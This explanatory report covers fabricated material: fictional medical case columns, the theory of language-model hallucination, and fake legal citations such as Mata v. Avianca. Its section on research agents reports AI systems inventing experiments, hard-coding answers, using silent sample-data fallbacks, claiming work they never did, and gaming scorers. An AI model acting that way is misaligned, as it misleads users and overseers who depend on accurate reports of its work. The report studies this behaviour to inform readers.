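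The *Lancet* report has since been discredited as well, for a different reason. The journal retracted it in November 2026, after the hospital's inquiry found that the authors had left out key data, including the codeine level in the baby's blood and the presence of codeine in his stomach. The inquiry classed this as falsification. Retraction Watch's *Lancet retracts report by former SickKids pediatrician on infant’s death* (2026) reports that Koren had used the case for years to argue that codeine could kill breastfed babies.

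The baby's mother disputes that the omission changes anything. She still has the original draft, which contained the blood levels, and says they were cut after *The Lancet* asked for a much shorter version. The journal confirms it asked for cuts but holds authors responsible for what they leave out. The retraction doesn't state whether codeine is safe for nursing mothers, and doctors still disagree.

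It is hard to say how much harm Baby Boy Blue did by itself. Juurlink and colleagues studied about 170,000 new mothers and found that many who received opioid prescriptions appeared to avoid breastfeeding, which he attributes to the warnings. Others received stronger and more addictive opioids instead of codeine. If the warnings were mistaken, these are serious harms, but most of them stem from the *Lancet* report. The column contributed by making the report harder to doubt, even for its most persistent critic.

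### How many papers relied on the columns

Two published counts of how far the 138 columns spread look very different. Retraction Watch searched for all of them in Semantic Scholar, a free index of research papers, and found that 61 had been cited at least once, for a total of 218 citations. The Investigative Journalism Bureau found at least 117 citations in peer-reviewed publications, and at least 2,194 citations of those publications in other papers. The bureau wrote in its headline that the fictional cases "affect more than 2,000 studies".

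The figures of 218 and 117 are both counts of direct citations, and they probably differ because the bureau counted only peer-reviewed work. The figure of 2,194 is a count of citations to the papers that cited a column. If a review of childhood injuries uses one column among a hundred sources, and 50 later papers cite the review for its conclusions about bicycle helmets, all 50 count towards the 2,194, though none of them has anything to do with a fictional patient. An indirect citation can pass on an error, but the total doesn't show how often that happened.

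Even the direct counts are hard to interpret. Gizmodo's *Medical Journal Admits 138 of Its Case Reports Were Entirely Made Up* says that other papers cited the fictitious cases 218 times "as fact". But the columns also contained real statistics from the surveillance programme, so a paper that cites one for the number of reported syphilis cases is citing a real figure. Someone would have to read the citing sentences to find out how many authors relied on an invented patient. This would take perhaps a week for 218 citations, and the result would be more useful than either total.

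Robinson said it hardly matters for most of the columns, because nearly all of them described well-recognised conditions, such as congenital syphilis or hepatitis C, for which nobody would cite a single case. That is a fair point, since an invented child with syphilis illustrates what doctors already know from thousands of real cases, and a reader who believes the child is real still learns something true. But "Baby Boy Blue" illustrated a disputed claim, and readers took the case as evidence for it.

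That is also why Juurlink thinks a correction is inadequate and wants the journal to retract the column. The new notice states that the boy is fictional, but the column still says breast milk nearly killed him.

### Labelling 138 columns at once

The corrections soon proved wrong about at least one patient. Farah Abdulsatar, a paediatrician in London, Ontario, found her column on the list, although her case was real. She had already published it in another journal and cited that article in the column. She said the editor admitted that the journal had overlooked this during review, but told her that correcting the correction "would be difficult".

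The journal had added the same sentence to every column, apparently without asking each author whether it was true. Abdulsatar thought the response "too quick for them to have done any investigation". The society said it needed a notice properly linked to every column in the searchable databases. That is a good reason to add notices to all 138 columns at once, but it doesn't justify using the same wording in each.

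Nobody knows how many other real patients are on the list. The older columns are the obvious place to look, because for more than a decade the written instructions asked for clinical examples from the surveys, and an author who took them literally would have sent in a real case. The society says it asked investigators for fiction, and staff may have done so by email or telephone. After 25 years, some of the authors will have forgotten, retired or died. Labelling each column when it was written would have taken only one question to its author.

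The journal could have avoided the new error with a notice that the series generally used fictional cases and that it had not yet confirmed that this one was fictional. That would have warned readers immediately and been accurate for Abdulsatar's column too. The journal could then have written to the authors and replaced each notice as they replied. Instead, a doctor who finds her column will discard a real observation and may question the earlier article it cites.

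The notices also reach only people who look at the columns. The papers, the thesis and the court case that had already cited the columns still describe Baby Boy Blue as a patient whom two doctors treated in 2010.

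## Why AI tools fill gaps with invented content

A language model invents references in the same way as it produces accurate ones, by choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. The user assumes the reference is real, so there may be nobody who knows it is invented. By contrast, Michael Rieder knew that Baby Boy Blue was fictional, and Elsevier knew that nobody had written "The art of writing a scientific article".

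### How a missing fact becomes a plausible one

Suppose a doctor asks a language model to turn her notes into a discharge summary, the document that a hospital sends to a patient's GP. These summaries usually list blood results, but the notes don't give this patient's potassium level. The model writes "Potassium:" because most summaries have that line, and then has to generate something to follow it. In the summaries it was trained on, that was nearly always a number, typically between 3.5 and 5. Few had "not measured" there, because a doctor with no result would normally have left the line out. Unless the prompt or later training makes the model more likely to write that the result is missing, it will tend to write something like 4.1.

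This is an in-band value, and it is more convincing than the clinic's 1 January 1900, which looks odd. A model tends to pick a value near the middle of the normal range, so a reader has no reason to query it.

The same process can also invent facts that have no normal range, such as a person's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, year and university. All the titles suited a researcher in machine learning, and ChatGPT named the right university, but every title and year was wrong.

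None of those chatbots searched the web, and the tests date from May 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would fail. But they show which parts of an answer a model can get right without knowing the facts. Anyone who knew Kalai's field could have made up a plausible title, but the real one can't be worked out from his field, so a model must either have learned it or look it up.

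### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, turn this into a mathematical argument. They compare writing with judging whether a given statement is valid, which ought to be easier. In their test, half the statements are true and the other half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take the test if a statement counts as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that wrote only true statements would therefore also be good at recognising them. If the true and false statements are impossible to tell apart, a model that has learned the usual probabilities must write some false ones.

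In its simplest form, their result is:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies at the chosen cut-off. It should be small after the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a large body of text, because that training pushes the probabilities towards the frequencies in the text.

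If a model has never seen a person's birthday and can't answer "I don't know", it has one correct date and 364 wrong ones to choose from. With nothing to go on, it gives each date the same probability and judges whether a date is correct no better than a coin toss, so its error rate in judging is 0.5. The formula then gives an error rate in writing of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7 per cent. This matches the result of picking one of 365 dates at random, which is wrong 364 times out of 365 on average.

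The paper estimates how many facts are in this position using a method from Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species she had seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should similarly get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get Einstein's wrong, because his birthday appears often in the text.

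AI tools probably invent references for much the same reason they invent birthdays. Thousands of papers cite the most famous studies, but the details of an ordinary study of phones in schools may appear only a few times in the training text, and a model can't work out the volume number from the topic.

The theory explains what a model invents better than it explains mock content that a model copies from somebody else. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defined a fact as a statement that belonged to the source documents, whether or not it was true. By that definition, a chatbot that learned about bixonimania from the hoax preprints and repeated it would not have hallucinated. The 2025 paper defines errors as falsehoods, but its proof assumes that the training text contains none. Kalai and his co-authors expect more errors when the text contains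 some.

They also reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered from a database of questions and answers, used a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know" would never invent anything. Companies do a second stage of training partly to make their models invent less, so the harder question is why the models still invent things afterward.

### Why guessing scores better than "I don't know"

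The paper's explanation is that the tests companies use to compare their models reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know."

Suppose two models are tested on 100 questions. Both answer 60 correctly, and their best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25 per cent chance of being right. One model answers "I don't know" to those 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

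| Points lost for a wrong answer | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

Under the usual rule, in the top row, the model that told its users 30 falsehoods wins by 10 points. A penalty reverses the order. Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence threshold t in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75 per cent the penalty is 3 points. (The paper's own example says 2, which is a slip.)

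"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular tests and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software and earns credit if the repaired program passes automatic checks. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale of 1 to 10. The paper suggests that even WildBench may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented content.

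The arithmetic is clearly right, and the paper calls the proof trivial. The claim that this scoring explains why hallucination persists has weaker support. The paper doesn't compare two otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules, which would be the obvious test. It reprints an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before the second stage of training and less closely afterwards. That fits the paper's account but also fits several others, since the second stage changes many things at once.

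They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories for a biography containing 50 facts, because their scheme counts one wrong date the same as an entirely invented biography. Connecting a model to a search engine reduces errors, but when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores higher than "I don't know".

A penalty also works only when the grader can recognise a wrong answer. This is easy when the answer is a birthday, but much harder when it is a 20-page report whose figures come from a program the grader hasn't read.

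### When an agent's data source fails

An agent whose program can't reach the company's sales database could report the problem and stop, or it could add a few lines that load sample figures whenever the connection fails. Programmers often do this, reasonably, so that they can work on a report before they have access to the data. With the sample figures, the program runs without errors and produces a report. The agent then summarises its work. Such summaries usually describe what the program is meant to do, which is to fetch and present the sales figures, and may not mention that the figures in this report are samples.

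Each step here is ordinary, but the result is a silent fallback. It resembles guessing on a test. If finishing earns a point and stopping earns nothing, submitting sample figures scores better on average than stopping whenever there is any chance that the grader will accept them. A 3-point penalty for detected inventions would help only if detection were fairly common. If the grader catches a fraction d of them, an invention earns (1 − d) − 3d points on average, or 1 − 4d, so inventing still scores better than stopping when the grader catches fewer than one in four.

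Real systems use the existence of an output as a sign of success. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, describe an agent system they built at the University of Tokyo to extend published machine learning papers. The system ran each program the agent wrote and classed it as free of bugs if a results file appeared. A later stage continued until the results beat those of the original paper. For one paper, the agent often beat them by using a processing step that made its scores meaningless. A specialist would have noticed the problem at once, but the rule for ending the stage depended only on the scores.

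Agents sometimes write the answer directly into the program. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, describe an agent asked to search for the best design for correcting errors in a quantum computer. The program it submitted contained a real search, but ran it only if somebody changed a setting, and otherwise printed a stored answer. The agent explained this in a note at the top of the code, but anyone who only ran the program would have mistaken the stored answer for a fresh calculation. The answer may have been correct, since it probably came from an earlier run of the search.

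### Invented experiments after a failed run

Most of the detailed evidence on what happens when an experiment fails comes from research agents, because readers can compare what the agents claimed to run in their papers with the logs of what they ran.

For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine learning workshops. For the experimental stage, they gave ten of these to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They report that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80 per cent of cases. In analysing comments from the human and AI reviewers, they repeatedly found that a program had failed to run and the agent had then supplied results anyway.

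The 80 per cent figure appears to rest on those ten tasks, so it represents about eight runs, and "fabricated or invalid" covers honest mistakes as well as invented numbers. The model is also old by now. In the benchmark's writing stage, three models wrote papers from the experimental output, and AI judges marked all three roughly two points out of ten higher for clarity than for soundness. The models could write a clear paper whether or not the experiments behind it were any good.

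Miyai and colleagues saw an AI agent invent experiments in response to review comments. Their system sent each draft to an AI reviewer, then asked the agent that had written it to respond to the comments. One typical comment was that the paper lacked thorough ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what each part contributes. The agent could not run new experiments at this stage, but it often added ablation studies that nobody had carried out, and the review score went up.

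The reviewer's comment had the same effect as the empty potassium line because it called for a familiar kind of section and the agent had no data for it. The higher score then made the invention look like an improvement. The AI reviewer could not have caught it, because it had access only to the paper and not to the experiment's files. A human reviewer at a journal usually wouldn't have those files either.

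The Tokyo team first told the agent not to invent data or results if a reviewer asked for an experiment it could not do. It still tended to invent them. Giving the agent well-organised summaries of real experiments, with settings and outcomes, helped more. Once it had enough real results to write about, the instruction worked better. The team also had a program convert the ablation results into finished tables so that the agent didn't have to copy the numbers, which greatly reduced copying errors.

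Neither measure solved the problem. When the authors compared three of the final papers with the code and results, they found several descriptions of additional experiments that had never been run. These were in secondary sections on ablations and analysis, which readers check less closely than the main results. Review scores were also an unreliable guide to how much content was invented. For one of the three source papers, the authors rejected two versions that scored higher than the one they chose, because those versions contained more invented numbers and claims.

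The report doesn't give rates for any of this, so it's unclear how much the summaries helped. But the finding fits the account by Kalai and colleagues rather well. A model told not to invent content is still expected to write an ablation study, and a table of real results gives it something true to write.

### A meta-analysis with made-up inputs

Fei and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They turned 100 published papers into research tasks and gave each one to eight combinations of a language model and agent software, for a total of 800 runs. Each agent had to plan a study, find sources, run an analysis, write a report and review its own work. Another agent then compared every report with the code, data and logs behind it.

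In one task, the agent, running the Chinese model MiniMax-M3, attempted a meta-analysis of studies of weight gain. When it tried to read one study's results, the tool that fetched the page returned a message that the numbers were in images it could not read and that it could not "fabricate or estimate" them. The agent then wrote a program that calculated an average for each group from scraps of description and an assumed starting value. In a code comment, it wrote that "we reconstruct" the averages.

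The rest of the calculation was conventional. The program computed effect sizes, which are differences between groups divided by the spread of the measurements, and pooled them with those from other studies. The report concluded that the highest dose had a significantly negative effect, with a p-value of 0.047. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the treatment did nothing, and researchers conventionally take values below 0.05 seriously. This value was so close to 0.05 that slightly different assumptions about the missing averages could have raised it above that threshold.

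Fei and colleagues call this a borderline case because some of the inputs were real and the agent described the step as reconstruction. That seems fair to the agent. Researchers also estimate missing values, but accepted methods for doing so add uncertainty to the final result to account for the guesswork. Here the agent's guesses were treated as measurements, so the p-value looked as precise as one calculated entirely from measured data.

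Outright invention of results was fairly rare, but varied greatly between models. The judging agent found it in 3 of 100 runs each with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. It found nonexistent or untraceable sources in 13 runs with GLM-5.2 and 61 with GPT-5 mini, the lowest and highest counts. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, the experts rejected about 15 per cent of the faults the judge reported, and the judge missed about a fifth of those they had found. The paper doesn't give the judge's accuracy for each type of fault, but errors on that scale probably wouldn't account for the difference between 3 and 36 runs.

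Unsupported claims were much more common, and stronger models made them almost as often. In 72 per cent of runs, the code did something different from what the report described. In 60 per cent, the report contained claims that nothing in the run supported. The evidence against these claims was usually in a folder the agent had created.

An agent might score higher by inventing content than by stopping. Qwen3.7-Max abandoned one task after writing a plan and rightly received zero, but the same rule would have given zero to an agent that stopped because it could not read the tables in its sources. The meta-analysis with made-up inputs scored 0.21 out of 1. Another agent received full marks even though its report described a cross-check of 44 passages in two historical texts that appeared nowhere in its code. Agents saw no scores while working on open-ended tasks like these two, so the scores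 can't have caused them to invent content. But a company that trained agents on a similar scale would be rewarding them for it. On tasks with a measurable target, agents could see their scores as they worked, and one running GLM-5.2 called the scoring service 128 times and kept the best-scoring settings.

In one of the study's failures, an agent running GLM-5.2 had to record the weakest point of its own work, and its final submission still read "To be filled in Stage F". The agent skipped its review, but anyone who opens the file can see this from the unfilled placeholder.

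### What the strictest audit found

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, who proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, with no time limit and up to five chances to resume work. Each of the 135 resulting submissions had to include a paper, its code and the logs. Among other rules of conduct, the instructions required every number in the paper to match a log entry.

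Only 21 of the 135 passed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra accounted for 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol for 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 for 4. The other six agents never passed.

A submission failed if it broke a single rule, so not all of the 114 failures were frauds. The most common problem, found in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence. Sixty-eight claimed work that the agent had not completed, which is the category closest to invention. Only 2 presented hard-coded results as computed ones. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later paper on the same submissions, is about real numbers that the agents misattributed.

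Strictness explains only part of the result. Lowering the pass mark to 90 per cent of the rules raises the number of passes from 21 to 31, but the same six agents still have none. A better reason for caution about the top of the ranking is that the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the model with the best score. It graded each submission four times, and a pass required three matching verdicts. This reduces random error but would not remove a consistent bias towards its own style of work.

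False claims of completed work fell sharply in the newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each made them in 9 of 15 submissions and Opus 5 in 11, but Opus 5.5 made them in only 2. GPT-5.6 Sol made them in 4 and GPT-6 Astra in 1. The samples are small, and GPT-6 Astra graded its own submissions, but the results suggest that companies can train much of this behaviour away.

Some false claims came from faulty checking. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, and took the list of expected experiments from the launcher instead of the plan. The checker reported all 41 experiments complete, although four planned ones were missing. The agent kept relying on that figure in later reviews. Lee and colleagues read the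 logs of 64 runs by hand and found overly lenient checking of this general kind in 58.

### Agents that reported their failures

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two long case studies that had a different outcome. In each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget to work on the central question of a machine learning paper that was not yet public. The researchers who wrote the machine learning papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

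They rejected both papers. But when Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and code, they found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better story. Both agents had started with more marketable claims, dropped them when the tests failed and written up negative results. In one run, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

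These agents could delegate work to subagents, and the logs contained five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported a result. The lead agent, which had specific instructions to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five, and none reached the final drafts. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, and that agent reported a negative finding as well.

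This is evidence that a long, unsupervised project under heavy pressure to produce something doesn't have to end in invention. But there were only three runs, and the team found five misreports and may have missed others. Although the agents were honest about data, they were not cautious in their conclusions. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no usable signal existed after trying a few signals without success.

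Opus 4.8 appears in all the 2026 studies. It invented results in 3 per cent of its runs in the study by Fei and colleagues, claimed work it hadn't done in 9 of 15 submissions in that by Lee and colleagues, and made no such claims in either of its final papers in that by Kirgis and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted, and some may come from the tasks. Lee and colleagues required a long list of experiments and files, so an agent that fell short had many opportunities to claim something it hadn't done. The agents in the case studies could choose their own experiments and were allowed to finish with a negative result.

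Instructions seem to help more when they ask for a check than when they only forbid invention. The lead agent's instructions told it to check what the subagents reported. OpenAI's November announcement of its newest models, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), gives another example. The models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

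Long projects add another difficulty because agent software compresses earlier text to make room for new work. The agents in the case studies gradually stopped following explicit rules about time and length, which Kirgis and colleagues attribute partly to this compression. A first-day note that certain figures were only samples could be lost in the same way, and then neither the agent writing the report on the sixth day nor its readers would know that the figures were invented.

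## Invented legal citations in court filings and court orders

Courts have documented fabricated citations better than any other institution, because a judge who finds that a brief relies on a nonexistent case usually has to decide how to respond, and that decision is normally public. The most famous of these decisions came from a lawsuit over an airline's serving cart.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying a metal cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave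 him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

Schwartz later gave his chat history to the judge, P. Kevin Castel, who quotes the first prompt in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). It began "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused). ChatGPT agreed in general terms but cited no cases. Schwartz then typed "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". Castel wrote that ChatGPT responded by making cases up.

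Schwartz did not ask in any of these prompts whether his argument was right. If he had searched a legal database for supporting cases and found none, he would have learned something useful about the argument. But a language model asked for more cases is likely to write more, whether or not any exist.

Peter LoDuca, Schwartz's colleague for more than 25 years, signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. LoDuca checked it for flow and grammar but read none of the cases it cited. Two weeks after he filed it, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven by name in quotation marks. Castel also searched, could not find several of the cases, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies of them.

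The lawyers sent the judge excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. They admitted that they could not find one other case, which they said "was cited by the Court in Varghese". ChatGPT had invented *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Schwartz had already looked for it and found nothing, but he did not mention this. At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases.

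Reading the excerpt would have been a better check. It starts as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had denied boarding on an overbooked flight. It breaks off without a conclusion. Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, and he made clear that the fine was mostly for what they did after Avianca's reply. He wrote that "the record now would look quite different" if they had owned up in March or April.

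Invented citations are easily repeated by accident. By this point in the proceedings, the lawyers had hired lawyers of their own, whose first brief to Castel mistakenly listed three of the fake cases in its table of authorities. The new lawyers noticed and corrected the error themselves.

### What happened to Varghese

Castel attached to his opinion a copy of Varghese watermarked "DO NOT CITE OR QUOTE AS LEGAL AUTHORITY". Elsevier's sample reference and the fictional paediatric cases had lacked this kind of marker.

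The watermark on the fake case, which was included in an appendix to the ruling, failed almost immediately. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how a University of North Carolina law librarian kept checking Westlaw and Lexis on the night of the ruling. Both services took in the full text of the fake case and added links to the citations inside it, several of which were also fake. This probably happened because their systems process an appendix in the same way as the rest of an opinion, and a watermark warns only people who look at the page.

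Within a few days, both companies had replaced the text with a picture of the fake case and added disclaimers. Readers can still examine the picture, but the software can't turn the words in it into links.

The warning seems to have worked. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 times by Westlaw's. Only one had cited Varghese, to explain the danger of fake cases. Elsevier's phantom article, which had no warning, received more than 500 citations. This comparison slightly overstates the warning's effect, because Varghese is probably the most notorious fake case in American law and few lawyers would now cite it by accident. Hundreds of less famous invented cases appear in other rulings, so Lexis and Westlaw now put a notice on any decision that discusses them.

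In 2026 Westlaw's notice described the citations as "unverified" and "likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel", and said that they "are not attributable to the Court" and that links were unavailable. Lexis was replacing its 2023 wording with a box that warns of "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", next to a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark. It also planned to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see whether the citation was invented, a real citation had an invented name, or a real case had an invented quotation or ruling.

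The invented case *Varghese* was cited to page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, but that page belongs to a real case, *J.D. v. Azar*. UNC Law Library found that Lexis and Westlaw had occasionally linked a fake case to the real one at the same citation. A reader who clicked would see an unrelated ruling and might well assume the link was wrong. Lexis's new system is meant to leave suspect citations unlinked, and the librarian expected Westlaw to follow.

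Lexis's notice is better than Westlaw's for most purposes. It describes the citation's status, which an editor can check, while Westlaw's offers a guess about its origin. Westlaw's notice also says that the citations are not the court's, which would be wrong on the orders in which judges have relied on fake cases. But Lexis's wording, "may be invalid", is too weak for Varghese, because the clerk of the court that supposedly decided it told Castel that the decision was not authentic. If Lexis labeled each citation separately, it could use firmer wording for the clear cases and stay cautious about the rest.

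### How many cases there are

Most figures on the problem come from Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. In April 2025, he started a public database of rulings on AI-invented material to find out whether it was a real issue. The database had 1,455 cases in May 2026. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

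Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists cases in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. An opponent's accusation alone doesn't qualify, though Charlotin makes a few exceptions at his discretion. He says he is not tracking all fake citations, so the database omits any that nobody noticed, any that a judge noticed but ignored without comment, and any in a dispute that the parties settled before a ruling. Coverage is best in the United States, where court documents are easiest to obtain. A separate British tracker had reached 100 cases, including suspected ones, when Lee (2026) reviewed it in October in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

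The database lists a ruling from Western Australia, six weeks before *Mata*, on an appeal by a self-represented man who had cited fictitious authorities.

Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 of more than 2,000 cases, about 40 per cent, involved licensed lawyers. The proportion is about the same in the United States.

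Lexis and Westlaw have flagged fewer decisions than Charlotin has found. At the start of June 2026 he had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had flagged 889 and Westlaw 797. Most of the gap is in state courts, where he had about 340, Lexis 216 and Westlaw 152. Some of it may come from rulings that the two services don't carry or that don't repeat the fake citation.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first half or so of the fourth. Counts for recent quarters will rise somewhat as Charlotin finds rulings he missed. These figures leave 944 cases from before 2026. In late January the database held only 912 cases, at least 50 of them from that month, so he must have added 80 or more older rulings since. An addition of that size, about 9 per cent, would shrink the fall between the first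 and third quarters but not remove it. The fourth quarter is too incomplete to say much about.

Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. He also thinks the problem is smaller than its publicity suggests: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The 2,334 rulings are a tiny number compared with everything courts receive in a year, but nobody has sampled ordinary filings to see how many contain a fake citation that escaped notice.

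### Which lawyers, and what happens to them

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers in 114 American cases from the database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40 per cent had 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56 per cent of cases and the defendant in 31 per cent.

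This fits *Mata*, where a small firm with a cheap research subscription took on an unfamiliar area of law. But the study doesn't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless, which would require knowing what share of all filings they write. If they write most filings, they would account for most of the study's cases even at the same error rate. Large firms can also afford staff to check citations before filing, so their invented citations may never reach a court.

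Only 34 of the 114 rulings named an AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, and Westlaw's AI tools in six. Using a specialised legal product evidently doesn't guarantee that citations are real, although the period covered ended more than a year ago and the products have changed since.

The penalties are mostly mild. Of 50 rulings that Charlotin lists for 9 to 23 January 2026, 21 ended in a warning and only five in a fine or an order to pay costs. Judges are gentler with people who have no lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases in New York's state courts over a year, six of them involving people without a lawyer, and found no big fines against non-lawyers.

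Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge found fictitious citations in three filings by a California lawyer, barred him from the Massachusetts insurance case, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct. The magistrate fined two of them but spared the third, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

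There is little sign that fines have stopped people. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite all the news stories, training courses and warnings from judges. Coale (2026) reports in *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* that the lawyer in that case was fined $2,500 after giving evasive answers about the citations, nearly three years after *Mata* had made the consequences of evasion widely known. Deterrence might partly explain the decline later in the year, but Charlotin's explanation is simpler. A model that invents fewer cases will produce fewer bad briefs even if lawyers check no more than before.

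### Fake authority in judges' own orders

A fake case in a brief is part of one side's argument, but once a judge cites it in an order, it helps decide the dispute and stays in the order until someone challenges it.

Nimat Shahid's husband divorced her in Georgia in 2022 after notifying her by publication, a procedure for people whose address is unknown. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not made a proper effort to find her. The trial court refused. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals found that the trial court's order relied on two cases that do not exist.

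The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited the same two cases in her response to Shahid's request, and the order appeared to be her draft. Judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare their orders, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The practice saves time, but one side's citations can end up in an order without anyone checking them before the judge signs it. Watkins made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the fake cases in the order.

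When Shahid appealed and pointed out the invented citations, Lynch filed a brief that did not respond to the point and in which 11 of the 15 case citations were invented or irrelevant. She used one of the invented citations to support a demand for legal fees. The appeals court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could.

The fake cases may have saved Shahid's appeal. She had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing, and without one an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The judge's ruling cited two nonexistent cases, which was enough to overcome that presumption. The ruling might have survived if the cases had been real but badly misread.

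Two federal judges withdrew orders in the summer of 2025. In New Jersey, Julien Neals issued a decision on 30 June in a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers sent him a list of errors, and he withdrew the decision the next day. It had attributed two quotations to the defendants that they apparently never made. It had also attributed words to earlier decisions that did not contain them, and described some successful motions to dismiss as having failed. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, repeated the list in a letter asking for an explanation. Neals later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research without authorisation, and that the decision had been "released in error – human error".

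Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, had to replace a temporary restraining order in a teachers' union case three days after issuing it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law and references to people who did not appear in the case among the faults in orders by Wingate and another judge. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that an early draft went onto the public docket without the usual checks.

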